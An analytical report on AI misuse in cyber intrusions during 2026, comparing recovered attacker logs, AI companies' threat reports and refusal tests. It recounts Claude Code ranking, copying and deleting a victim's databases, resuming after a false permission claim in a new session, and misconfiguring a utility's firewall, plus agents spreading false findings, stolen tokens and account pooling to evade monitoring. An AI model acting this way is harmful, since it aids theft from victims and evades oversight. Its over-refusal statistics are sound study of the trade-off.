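In August 2026 the company Gambit Security described three unrelated threat actors who used AI in different ways. SOC Prime's *AI Across the Cyber Intrusion Lifecycle* (2026) says that the attackers' security mistakes exposed their infrastructure and their conversations with AI. Talos also benefited from attackers' carelessness.

One was a suspected ransomware operator, someone who locks victims' files and demands payment. Gambit linked this person, with medium confidence, to The Gentlemen, a ransomware-as-a-service operation, which supplies its malware to other criminals. In late June 2026 the operator used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside six organizations, including an Australian energy utility and companies in finance, manufacturing and food services. Gambit also connected the operator to two earlier break-ins. This report says "suspected"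 because Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes data theft in these intrusions but no locked files or ransom demand.

Claude's most distinctive contribution was helping the operator decide what to steal. At one victim, the operator already had access and asked which databases mattered most. Claude ranked them and picked out the live production database and the store of client documents. An intruder unfamiliar with a company's business could easily have spent hours working out which of its servers held anything valuable. Claude also copied two databases at the operator's request, transferred one copy to the operator's machine and then deleted that copy from the victim's server.

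In another of the intrusions, Claude stopped because it was working on a live production system and nobody had confirmed the owner's permission. When the operator opened a new session, claimed to have permission to test the target, and repeated the request, Claude complied.

The operator started a new session and changed the story at the same time, so it is hard to know which change worked. The new session may have mattered a good deal, because a model usually starts a session without the previous conversation, so whatever had made Claude suspicious was probably gone. In Talos's Android TV case, the operator stayed in the same conversation, and the model became firmer as the evidence built up.

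Claude also made a serious mistake at the Australian utility while trying to change the settings of a firewall, the device that controls which traffic can enter and leave a network. When its first attempts failed, it edited a copy of the whole configuration and loaded that onto the firewall, after which nobody could reach it. Falcon Internet (2026) reports that Claude noted the error in its log. An outage like this could alert the victim or cause damage the attacker never intended. Such damage is a worrying possibility at an energy company, although Help Net Security reports no effect on the energy supply. Elsewhere, the AI left labels and descriptions of its own activity on victims' systems, where a defender might find them.

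Gambit's second case was Zerofot, an operation that collected passwords and keys people had left in publicly accessible files. Its operator built the main tool with Codex and Claude Code, and told Codex that the work was for an authorized security competition. The Chinese-speaking operator in Talos's logs, who wanted to watch surveillance cameras, gave a similar excuse. Between 5 April and 23 May 2026, Zerofot gathered 2,975 validated keys and other credentials, about 60 a day, from 1,742 computers. They included 661 private keys for logging in to servers remotely, according to Falcon Internet, and others gave access to accounts at cloud and AI companies.

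"Validated" means the tool had tried the credentials on the services they belonged to, so 2,975 is more meaningful than a count of everything that looked like a password. But the figure apparently relies on the tool's own checks, which could be as unreliable as the bulk-mail platform's delivery counts.

The third operator used a program called RAGE to break into exposed services, collect credentials and install cryptocurrency miners. AI appears to have written RAGE and many of its accompanying scripts. While running, RAGE also queries a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek for advice on managing the hijacked machines. In one break-in, the operator found keys to the victim's cloud account in an exposed database and used them to search the account for more credentials. This case is a clearer example of AI use in illicit mining than that of Talos's Turkish-speaking operator, whose conversations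 never mentioned the mining tools.

### Government systems and web servers

Hunt.io's *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* covers more ambitious intrusions. The targets included the archives of Taiwan's Kuomintang party, Indonesia's foreign ministry and industrial computers in Vietnam. The operator's software, SecFlow, divided the work among specialist agents, much as Hephaestus did. It could run them on Claude or on two Chinese model families, Qwen and DeepSeek, without changing how it assigned tasks. The operator may therefore have been able to switch models quickly if one refused a request.

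The choice of targets suggests espionage, but the most extensive break-in that Hunt.io confirmed was at a district government in Beijing, where the operator took 822 account records and some patient information. This is a reason to doubt that the operator, a Chinese speaker who also had targets in Taiwan, was working for the Chinese state. According to Hunt.io, AI agents organized the work, but the break-ins themselves relied on conventional scripts, published attack code and leaked passwords.

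SecFlow gives the best example of how an agent's mistake can spread. Although the operator had told agents to accept only findings with reproducible results, the system recorded, without adequate evidence, that one method of attack had worked. Agents on later tasks took this as fact, and they kept receiving assignments based on it although more than 27 follow-up tests failed. Shared notes save an operator from explaining everything again, but a false entry can waste a lot of the agents' time if nobody reads the notes critically.

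Cisco Talos had also studied an attacker's open server before the August post. In early 2026 it discovered a Chinese-speaking group, which it calls UAT-10147, that breaks into web servers to manipulate search results and steal data. Cisco Talos noticed an infected machine communicating with a download server and found that anyone could access the server's files. The files included a list of about 170,000 web addresses, which were potential targets, not victims.

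Talos attributes several scripts and a long attack guide in these files to AI. The guide records an intrusion into a real target and lessons from failed attempts, so the group was clearly using it for more than study. Talos describes finished documents here rather than conversations, so it is harder to tell what the model contributed and what the attackers told it. The group had also installed two ready-made AI tools. Talos saw the group break into a website with one, PentestGPT. Talos found the other, a scanner for flaws in source code, on the group's server but did not observe any attack based on its results.

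### Stolen and borrowed access to AI

The attacker in the OALABS case carried out the break-ins with a stolen copy of Claude Code. File dates showed that it had been in use for months, and the old sessions pointed to a software developer who ran it on a rented server, mostly to design websites. An intruder broke into that server on 2 February 2026, and two weeks later the complete installation was on a server the attacker controlled. OALABS could reconstruct this because the intruder used Claude during the compromise, and Claude Code recorded the activity. The working directory also contained archives of other stolen Claude installations, so using stolen copies was probably the attacker's usual practice.

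SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) explains that Claude Code and Codex keep files on the user's machine that contain tokens, which prove to the AI company that the user has already logged in. A thief who copies a valid token may be able to act as that user without knowing the password. The files can also hold tokens that renew the login, and sometimes keys to cloud services. Old conversations are stored there too, including any secrets the developer pasted into them.

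Other attackers steal only API keys. A program uses an API key to identify itself to an AI company, which charges the key's owner. Zerofot's haul included keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini. Anthropic (2026) describes a hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) who used stolen API keys to run a campaign against several victims. Axios reported that some people in Talos's own sample appeared to be using companies' accounts.

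People who don't want to steal access themselves can buy it. Researchers at Okta, a company that makes login software, found more than half a dozen services advertising illegal access to AI models on criminal forums and messaging apps. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes one that sells cheap access to Claude by exploiting the free credit that cloud companies offer, such as $100 from Amazon. Buyers take a risk because the seller can read everything they type.

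These methods make it harder for an AI company to stop an attacker by closing an account. If Anthropic had banned the account in the OALABS case, it would have cut off a web developer who was also a victim, and the attacker could have tried another installation from the archives. A customer of a service like Poison Claude loses even less, because the seller can open another account. The operator Hunt.io investigated sent some requests through private relays, so an AI company might see only the relay.

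Bans still interrupt the work, and they make stolen access less valuable because it may stop working at any moment. Warning the account's real owner could also alert them to a break-in they hadn't noticed. How much a ban slows an attacker depends mainly on how quickly they can replace the account, and someone who collects 60 credentials a day may not have to wait long.

Stolen installations can also mislead investigators. The OALABS files contained two people's work under one login, so a careless reader could have blamed the developer for the attacks. The CV gave a full name and educational details, and according to SlashGear, OALABS at first suspected that somebody had planted it as a false lead. It accepted the CV as the attacker's only after finding other evidence, including a home internet connection that the attacker had identified to Claude. Talos would have needed the same caution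 with any stolen accounts in its sample.

### Agreement among careless attackers

Other investigators also found that a false claim of permission often works. The OALABS attacker, the suspected ransomware operator and Zerofot all made one, as did an operator whose session transcripts the security company CloudSEK recovered. That operator kept a reusable statement in Chinese that the work was an authorized penetration test. CloudSEK found more than 12,000 records of administrator accounts that the operator had created on WordPress sites. The four operators had different projects and used several different models, so it is unlikely that Talos just came across a few conversations in which the models were unusually easy to fool.

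They also agree that agents make serious mistakes, but these rarely protected the victims. The suspected ransomware operator stole a database, and SecFlow's agents broke into government systems even though they also spent effort following up on a success that never happened.

The attackers' own carelessness is the most consistent finding, but also the least informative, because without it there would have been nothing to study. Cisco Talos remarks that "actors make mistakes and chatbots leave artifacts". The operators Gambit studied exposed their own conversations, and Hunt.io and Talos worked from open directories. The Bissa scanner's files also came from an exposed server, which had been active since at least September 2025, according to iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op*.

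This shared bias also affects the other findings. People who leave a server open may also be the ones who let an agent work unsupervised, so these cases may exaggerate how often agents go wrong. Attackers who gave up after a refusal are missing here for the same reason they are missing from Talos's sample. Some of the teams may also have studied the same attackers without knowing it, since Talos describes only eleven cases from a larger collection. More investigations of this kind would strengthen the evidence that these things happen, but would not show how often they happen among attackers who lock their servers.

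Unlike the attackers in the other cases, the one in the OALABS case didn't leave the files open to the internet. OALABS got them because a victim noticed the break-in and saved the evidence before cleaning up. The attacker had still made the mistake of storing everything on someone else's machine. If more victims kept copies of what intruders leave behind, investigators could study some of the attackers who don't leave their directories open.

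## What AI companies see in their own records

Most investigators who recovered attackers' logs could do so only because someone had left a server open. An AI company doesn't depend on such exposed servers, because every request to a model it hosts passes through its own. Its provider records, which are the account and usage data it holds about its customers, therefore also cover attackers who secure their servers and delete their logs.

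### What the records contain and where they stop

An AI company can see which account sent a request, how the model replied and whether a filter blocked it. It can also compare accounts and may notice that several are working on the same thing. The most useful records for judging guardrails are those of people who gave up after a refusal, since recovered files nearly always leave them out. A company could use these records to estimate how often its models refuse harmful requests, but it would still have to decide which requests were harmful, which is hard because so much security work is dual use.

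An AI company can see more from a coding agent than from an ordinary chatbot, because the model also receives the output of each command. The company may learn whether a login worked or what a stolen database contained. Attackers can also reveal details of their own operations. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* describes an Iranian group whose members posed as university students to get help with malware from Gemini. A script they asked about contained their encryption keys and the addresses of their control servers, and this information helped disrupt the wider campaign.

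An AI company's records stop when the user leaves, so if an attacker copies a program out of the conversation and runs it elsewhere, the company doesn't see what the program does. The company also can't distinguish a user who gave up after a refusal from one who switched to another company's model, as the operator who attacked Telegram apps may have done.

Some attackers deliberately make the records harder to read. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described software that pools accounts at several AI companies behind a single address, and scripts that automatically register paid accounts and immediately cancel them. Pooling can mix several people's requests in one account or spread one person's requests over many, so a company that reviews accounts one at a time might never see a whole operation. Google recommends looking for the pooling services'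 network traffic instead.

Outsiders also depend on what a company chooses to publish. The company has a reason to prefer cases that ended with a ban, although each one also shows that somebody was misusing its model.

### Google's three reports

Google published three reports in its series on AI misuse between May and November 2026. According to CyberInsider, the September edition draws on investigations at victims' organisations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, on Google's tracking of known attackers, and on detections by Google's own platforms. Only the platform detections are provider records, and many of the best-known cases in the series come from the other sources.

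The main case in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: From Prompting to Autonomy* (8 September 2026) is a theft of passwords and keys that took less than six hours. The attacker had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and used an AI coding chatbot, one prompt and a set of instruction files to build a system that scanned for weak targets and collected their credentials. The files contained instructions for the agents on managing the scans and dealing with errors, according to CyberInsider. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that thousands of credentials were compromised.

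Zerofot took about seven weeks to gather its 2,975 validated credentials, so this attacker was probably much faster, though Google's total may include untested credentials. The six hours also apparently exclude the original break-in.

Who did it is less certain. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) names TeamPCP, a criminal group known for planting malicious code in widely used software packages. CyberInsider and SiliconANGLE mention only a financially motivated actor.

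Mandiant investigated this case from the victim's side. Press accounts don't name the chatbot, so they can't show whether it refused any requests or whether its developer closed an account.

Google's knowledge of Gemini's users supports other parts of the report. SecurityWeek describes a group linked to China that used Gemini throughout its attacks, from gathering information to writing propaganda. It also describes an Iranian-backed group that used AI tools, including Gemini, to find e-mail addresses and translate messages for its targets. Google disables the accounts and projects it connects with such activity. These cases show more about what the attackers wanted from Gemini than about what they gained from it.

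#### A zero-day exploit that Google attributes to AI

The May report describes what Google believes is the first zero-day exploit it has found that an attacker developed with AI. The exploit let someone with a valid login get past two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, on a popular open-source tool for administering computers. Several prominent criminals were planning to use it against many victims at once. Google worked with the tool's vendor to disclose the flaw and thinks it may have stopped the criminals before they used the exploit.

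Google is highly confident that a model helped to find the flaw and write the exploit. The script had many explanatory comments, textbook formatting and a made-up severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. Google's better argument is that the developer had written a mistaken assumption about trust into the program, the kind of error that conventional scanning tools tend to miss and language models are good at spotting. That makes it plausible that AI found the flaw, though people find such errors too.

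Google doesn't think the criminals used Gemini. If they used another commercial model, the company that runs it may have a record of the conversation that would settle the question.

According to the same report, Google observed a North Korean group sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check attack code. Google also studied PROMPTSPY, malware that uses Gemini to decide which buttons to press on an infected Android phone. An AI company can disrupt malware like this while it is running by cutting off its access to the model. Google disabled the accounts and other assets connected with PROMPTSPY, but the malware's designers had prepared for losing access and could send infected phones a new key.

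In the May report, Google doesn't say how many accounts it disabled or how many people were behind them. Google can establish that particular groups used Gemini, but readers can't tell how common this was or what share of those groups Google caught.

#### An attack system on an open server

Google Threat Intelligence Group's newest *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), dated 16 November, includes a case that Google found much as Talos found its own. According to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, an exposed test server held a system called exploit_agent, along with data stolen from victims. The system compared popular web software before and after each security fix, worked out what the fix had repaired, wrote an attack and ran it against sites that might not have installed the update. Its operator seemed mainly interested in French media,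 entertainment and education websites.

Google had not previously seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting flaws without human involvement. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* points out that this is narrower than an intrusion in which AI handles every stage. The system could use models from several companies and models on the operator's own hardware, so a single AI company would probably have seen only part of its work.

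John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat group, told Hindustan Times that most attackers still target known, unfixed flaws, only faster and on a larger scale (*Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*). Talos's React2Shell case fits this description well.

Google can also show a trend over time, which Talos couldn't. NTN24 reports that the number of zero-day exploits rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, before jumping to 22 in August. These figures include attackers who didn't use AI, so the rise can't be attributed to AI without more evidence. One month is also too short to establish that the higher rate will last.

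Google's Mandiant handled several incidents in 2026 in which criminals ran AI models through a victim's cloud account. The resulting charges rarely appear in attackers' files. NTN24 reports that they exceeded $100,000 for a single day in some cases and totaled as much as $1 million in the worst.

### Anthropic's banned accounts

Anthropic has published the largest count. Its *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (June 2026) examined 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and compared their behaviour with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* gives a total of 13,873 recorded actions, or about 17 per account.

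The study covers far more activity than Talos's eleven cases, but it isn't a random sample either. Anthropic banned more accounts than the 832 in the study, and chose these because it knew enough about what their users had done. Somebody who asked for malware, was refused and left would rarely provide enough detail. The 832 accounts therefore probably overrepresent people who made some progress with their attacks, as Talos's sample does.

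The number of accounts may also differ from the number of attackers, since one person can open several accounts or share one with others. Even an exact count of banned attackers would not show how good Anthropic is at finding them. If Claude had 1,000 malicious users in a year, 832 bans would be an excellent result, but if it had 20,000, Anthropic would have missed about 96% of them. Nobody outside the company can tell which is closer, and Anthropic may not know either, since it can't count the attackers it failed to notice.

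#### The cases from December 2025 to August 2026

Anthropic's next publication, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), appeared on 10 September and describes individual operations in more detail. These cover seven kinds of harm, including cyber operations, fraud, surveillance and weapons development. Anthropic's threat intelligence team identified the operations, and the company states that it disrupted them all, used the lessons to improve its safeguards, and passed information to authorities and other companies where appropriate. Infostart's *Most androidos alkalmazásokból segített felhasználói adatokat lopni az AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic withdrew the users' access to Claude and banned their accounts.

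Some of the attackers had already gained a great deal. 24tv.ua's *Отчет Anthropic о злоупотреблениях со стороны Claude раскрывает подробности масштабных кибератак* describes how a Russian espionage group attacked more than 20 defence and diplomatic organisations in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe and stole documents about military drones. When security software detected the group's malware, AI rewrote the code until the software no longer detected it. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) is more careful about who was responsible, reporting only that the group's methods were consistent with those of Midnight Blizzard, which the US government has linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

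Criminals connected with ShinyHunters, a group known for large data thefts, used ten rented servers to search 1.8 million Android apps for keys that developers had left in the code. In one break-in, 24tv.ua reports, they took more than a terabyte of data, including bank card numbers and national identity numbers. In another, they attacked a software supplier and in 34 hours stole more than 2,100 login tokens for 40 companies' systems. Anthropic estimated that AI did nearly all the work in that attack, according to Infostart.

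These cases are better evidence of harm than many of Talos's because they link the use of a model to particular thefts. But they can't show how much harm an average attacker does with Claude, and Anthropic itself describes them as notable and novel examples rather than typical misuse.

Anthropic could also identify the models, which Talos rarely did. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Only one published case involved the newer Fable or Mythos-class models, and it concerned copying a model's abilities. The newer models may have better guardrails, but Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available only in June 2026, near the end of the period, and attackers who used it may have escaped notice so far.

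The copying cases show how hard it can be to shut out a determined user. Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of distillation, or training their own models on Claude's answers, without permission. CNA reports that Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba. They used more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic considers fraudulent, an average of roughly 43,000 exchanges per account. Alibaba did not immediately respond to CNA's request for comment.

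An attacker who breaks into companies needs far fewer exchanges than this and should be harder to spot by volume.

### An operator seen from both sides

One investigation combines recovered files with an AI company's account of the same attacker. Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the files of a Chinese-speaking attacker because the attacker's AI agent had exposed them. In response to a message from the attacker, the agent started a file server in the machine's main folder instead of an isolated one. This let outsiders read the attacker's access keys, target lists, attack scripts and session logs.

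The operator had been fairly careful until then, emptying folders after use and limiting what Codex stored on the machine. Unusually, the coding agent, rather than its user, made the mistake that gave investigators the evidence.

The agent ran on Hermes Agent, the framework used in the Thai finance ministry intrusion, with a DeepSeek model. Unit 42 recovered a session from 7 May 2026 in which the agent looked for targets largely by itself. It first examined 84 installations of one program and found a vulnerable version, but the target's settings blocked the attack. The agent judged the program not worth pursuing, surveyed ten other product families and chose a more widely used one. It sampled about 100 of 25,209 systems in China, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. None of its attempts had succeeded by the end of the recovered session.

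The operator had more success working by hand. Unit 42 confirmed that the operator stole data from three organisations and could run commands on 11 other systems. Together these are about 3% of the more than 460 targets that the operator or the agent tried to attack. There may have been other victims, because the operator had deleted one list of targets before Unit 42 saw the files.

Unit 42 thinks the agent failed only narrowly, because less careful settings would have let it in. That may be true of those targets, but the session is much stronger evidence that an agent can choose and change targets by itself than that it can break into them.

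#### What OpenAI could add

The files contained almost nothing about the operator's use of Codex. Unit 42 found signs that the operator had used it in folders for developing attacks, but found no conversations. No one could tell from these files alone whether Codex had helped, refused or done nothing.

The setting on the operator's machine didn't affect OpenAI's own records. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules. When the attempts continued, its safety systems flagged an account that OpenAI believes belonged to this campaign, and the company disabled it. OpenAI did this before Unit 42 shared any information, so it didn't need the exposed files to find the account.

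This is good evidence that detection can work, but OpenAI's brief statement doesn't give the number of refusals, the date of the ban or the requests that Codex carried out before it. Unit 42 noticed that the folders in which the operator had given Codex full access matched the successful attacks, so Codex may have helped with some of them, although Unit 42 couldn't verify this. The operator also reached Codex through an outside service that relays requests, which may be one reason OpenAI only "believes" the account was connected.

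Unit 42 suggests that controls at the Western companies probably led the operator to DeepSeek. The refusals make this plausible, but price, convenience or ease of access from China could also explain the choice. Unit 42 also thinks the operator was comparing products. The Claude Code files add little because they contain only ten entries, almost all tests of the connection or the model.

DeepSeek's records would probably be the most complete, because its model did most of the recorded AI work, but Unit 42 reports no information from the company. OpenAI's case ended with the operator's account disabled, but the operator could still use DeepSeek and several other Chinese models and carry out attacks manually.

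### Where the two kinds of evidence agree

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cursor do not appear to have replied publicly to Talos's analysis, but their threat reports support several of its findings. Google describes attackers who claimed to be security experts or students, much as the operators Talos studied claimed to own their targets or have permission to test them. Anthropic reported in September that people often supervised attacks while AI agents carried them out. Talos found a similar arrangement in Hephaestus and the Chinese-speaking operator's sessions.

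In a passage of its May report about attacks on AI systems themselves, Google writes that attackers have made no breakthrough in bypassing the core security logic of the leading models. This is consistent with Talos's finding that most of the actors it studied got help without sophisticated tricks, because someone who can get help with a false story doesn't need a breakthrough. Google gives examples of such stories in the same report.

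The larger difference is that Talos judges success by whether a model helped with a harmful request, while an AI company's threat team judges it by whether the team found the account and stopped it. Suppose an attacker spends three weeks using a model to break into companies before the AI company bans the account. Talos could find the attacker's server and correctly report that the guardrails had failed, and the AI company could correctly report that it had disrupted the operation. If the recovered logs ended before the ban, Talos would have no way of knowing about it.

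The companies' own cases also contain evidence that guardrails fail. ShinyHunters' associates and the Russian espionage group got useful work from Claude before Anthropic stopped them. The companies' reports, like Talos's, leave out the refusals that worked best, because a refusal that ended an attack at the first request would make a poor case study.

The companies also miss successful attackers whose requests look harmless, and they lose track of attackers who switch to a model they run on their own hardware. If these attackers also protect their files, they would appear in neither kind of evidence, though an investigation like Mandiant's at a victim's organisation might find them.

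The protection a ban gives depends on its timing. The associates of ShinyHunters took 2,100 login tokens in 34 hours, so a ban on the third day would have been too late for those 40 companies, though it might have protected later targets. The Russian-speaking fraud operator in Talos's logs worked with AI for months, so a ban in the first week could have interrupted most of that work, unless the operator had another account ready.

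## What measured tests show about refusals and skill

Recovered logs and AI companies' threat reports leave out the total number of requests, so neither can show how often models refuse. In a test, researchers know every request the model received and can count how many it refused. They can also give AI to some people and withhold it from others, which is the most reliable way to find out how much it helps novices and experts.

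### Student defenders and the models that refused them

Campbell, Kale and colleagues measured false refusals in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study for Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI models. They analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend working computer systems against professional attackers. The competition permitted this work, so an ideal model would have refused almost none of the prompts.

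The models refused 12.2% of the prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most often (19.5%), followed by GPT-4o (10.2%) and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 (6.6%). The rate also depended on the task. Models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening, which means changing a system's settings to make it more difficult to attack, and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. Refusing to help with hardening makes little sense as a precaution, since few attackers want their target to be more secure. (A botnet operator might, to keep rivals out.)

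Models refused 21.8% of student prompts that claimed authorization, for example by saying the user was on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of other prompts. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate these claims with attempts to trick them, or that a claim marks the request as sensitive. When the researchers removed the claims from refused prompts and tried again, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

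That experiment is less conclusive than it looks. A model's answers depend partly on chance, so some refused prompts would probably succeed if resent unchanged, and the paper doesn't report testing this. The published percentages also imply that only about 130 prompts contained a claim, so the fall from 21.8% to 13.7% is a difference of about 11 refusals. The most striking result, a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both a claim and a word such as "exploit", is probably based on about ten prompts.

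A program sorted the prompts and identified refusals by looking for set words and phrases. Three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand and found refusals in 35%, while the program had found them in 50%. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their refusal rates are upper bounds, but they may not be. Their figures imply that the program wrongly counted about 35 replies as refusals and missed about five real ones. Because the checked sample contained a much larger share of refusals than the full set, the missed refusals in the full set could roughly cancel out the false ones, and the overall rate of 12.2% may be close to the truth. Rates for small groups of prompts are less reliable. The paper doesn't give the number of hardening prompts, and their 43.8% refusal rate could come from as few as 16.

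Campbell (2026) describes the 12.2% as outright refusals in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary on Scale AI's website, and says the problem is larger if one also counts vague, unusable answers. According to the paper, the 12.2% already includes those answers.

All three models date from 2024, and each prompt received a single reply, so students couldn't explain or rephrase. The study is good evidence that those models often refused legitimate defenders' first requests, but it can't show how many students would eventually have got help or how newer models behave.

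### Newer models and their filters

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, reports a test of whether the models refuse malicious requests and help with permitted ones in Claude Code. The test used 61 malicious requests, including ones for malware and flooding tools, and 61 that Anthropic permits, such as requests to test websites for vulnerabilities. Each model received every request ten times.

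| Claude model | Permitted requests it helped with | Malicious requests it refused |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 99.7% | 83.6% |
| Mythos 5 | 99.0% | 90.7% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 90.7% |

The permitted requests sound more like attacks than much of what the students asked for, yet even Sonnet 5 helped with about 97% of them. So false refusals have probably become much rarer since 2024, at least in the models themselves. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ, Anthropic tested its own products, and running 61 requests ten times each is less informative than running 610 different requests.

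Opus 5 was the most helpful with permitted work but also helped with about one in six malicious requests. Anthropic found a similar trade-off between two generations of Sonnet. Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. But the trade-off isn't fixed, since Mythos 5 refused as many malicious requests as Sonnet 5 and helped with more of the permitted ones.

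These results leave out the filters that Anthropic puts around Fable, the version of the model for general use. The filters are separate programs that check conversations and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately makes them block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In June, after researchers at Amazon found a way around the existing filter, Anthropic added a stricter one and accepted that this would interrupt more ordinary coding and debugging.

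The testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that about 8% of tasks in its general index, mostly science questions, went to the older Opus 4.8 instead. A request blocked by Fable's filters therefore often gets a weaker model's answer rather than no answer, which matters to a defender who needs help quickly.

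Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 blocks significantly less defensive coding work than Fable 5 did, but still more than Opus 5. The company's billing rules also suggest that the cybersecurity filter is among the less accurate ones. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model answers, but only in the three categories where false alarms were rarest as of September 2026, and cybersecurity is not one of them.

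Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* (August 2026) complains that guardrails become more restrictive as models become better at hacking. This fairly describes Fable 5's filters, though the newsletter gives no refusal rates. The complaint doesn't fit the models in the table, which are far more capable than those of 2024 and helped with nearly all the permitted requests.

### How most refusals can be false

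Even a fairly accurate filter can turn away many more defenders than attackers if attackers are rare. Suppose a model receives 10,000 security requests, of which 1% are malicious, and a filter refuses 80% of the malicious ones and 12% of the rest. It refuses 80 malicious requests and 1,188 legitimate ones, so about 94% of the requests it refuses are legitimate.

The share of refusals that are false depends heavily on how many requests are malicious. If 10% of requests were malicious instead of 1%, the filter would stop 800 malicious requests and 1,080 legitimate ones, so 57% of its refusals would be false.

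Reducing the error rate on legitimate requests also makes a large difference. With 1% malicious requests and Opus 5's results from Anthropic's test, the model would stop about 84 malicious requests and 30 legitimate ones, so only about a quarter of its refusals would be false. For Mythos 5.1 the figure would be about 64%. (This treats every failure to help as a refusal. Everyday security questions may also cause fewer mistakes than the sensitive ones in the test.)

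A filter can do more good than harm even if a high share of its refusals are false. Most of the 1,188 people might lose only a minute rewording a question, while one of the 80 malicious requests might have led to a serious break-in. But delay is harmful to someone dealing with an attack in progress, as Hugging Face found when a model refused its forensic request. Stopping 80 requests also isn't the same as stopping 80 attacks, because an attacker can ask again.

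### Why claims of permission still worked for attackers

Talos found that claiming permission was often enough to get help, whereas the students' claims were associated with more refusals. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because about 78% of the students' prompts got through even with a claim. If an attacker had the same chance on each of two independent attempts, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time. The real chance is probably lower, since a model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse a similar one, but attackers can also change the request.

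*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that gave people hacking challenges and access to leading chatbots of 2025. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of that half, or one in five of all participants with AI, needed three or more follow-ups. The refusals made them less efficient, but a test that recorded only the first reply would not have captured the follow-ups.

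SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that in Anthropic's automated tests, Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive task when nobody tried to evade them. But a persistent automated attacker in those tests succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8.

The timing of a claim may matter too. A student who mentioned the competition in a first message did so unprompted, which may have made the request look suspicious. The OALABS attacker emphasized authorization more after a block, and the suspected ransomware operator claimed permission after Claude had stopped because nobody had confirmed it. A claim made at that point answers the model's stated objection. The Scale AI data has only one reply per prompt, so it contains no such exchanges.

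Talos's logs also show that claims often came before compliance, but not how much they contributed to it. A claim could slightly raise the chance of a refusal even if most people who make one still get help.

Newer models still accept claims of permission that they can't verify. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated investigations of each model, in which another AI model played the user and a judge model scored the behaviour. Mythos 5.1 accepted such claims more readily than Opus 5 and about as readily as Mythos 5. The scores can be used to compare models, but they don't measure the percentage of claims accepted.

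The malicious requests in Anthropic's test clearly broke the company's rules, but many of the attackers Talos studied hid their purpose behind stories, such as the Android TV operator's home network test. This is one reason the attackers got help despite the 90% refusal rates in the table. A model could do well on both halves of Anthropic's test and still help with disguised requests, because they resemble the permitted half.

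### Two meanings of Talos's claim about skill

Biasini and colleagues found that prior skill largely determines what people achieve with AI, which they call "a true force multiplier" in sophisticated hands. This finding combines a claim about who gets the best results with a claim about who gains the most, and those can be different people.

Suppose a novice can complete one of ten hacking tasks without AI and five with it, while an expert goes from eight to nine. The expert still does better, but the novice has gained four times as much. If AI strictly multiplied skill, it would help the expert more and widen the gap. Talos saw what people achieved with AI but not what they could have done without it, so its logs provide almost no evidence of how much they gained.

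The OALABS attacker doesn't fit well with Talos's claim about results, because OALABS judged the attacker unskilled, and 14 breaches are a much bigger result than a crude tool that barely works. The lack of any confirmed profit fits Talos's view better. OALABS may also have misjudged the attacker, since someone can write poor prompts and still know a good deal about finding victims or stealing accounts. One case also can't show what skill usually contributes, because that requires comparing people of known skill.

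### The RAND trial

The trial by Aguirre and colleagues comes closest to the right comparison. RAND, an American research institute, ran it for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Its 157 participants included novices and people with more technical experience. Only half, chosen at random, could use AI. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

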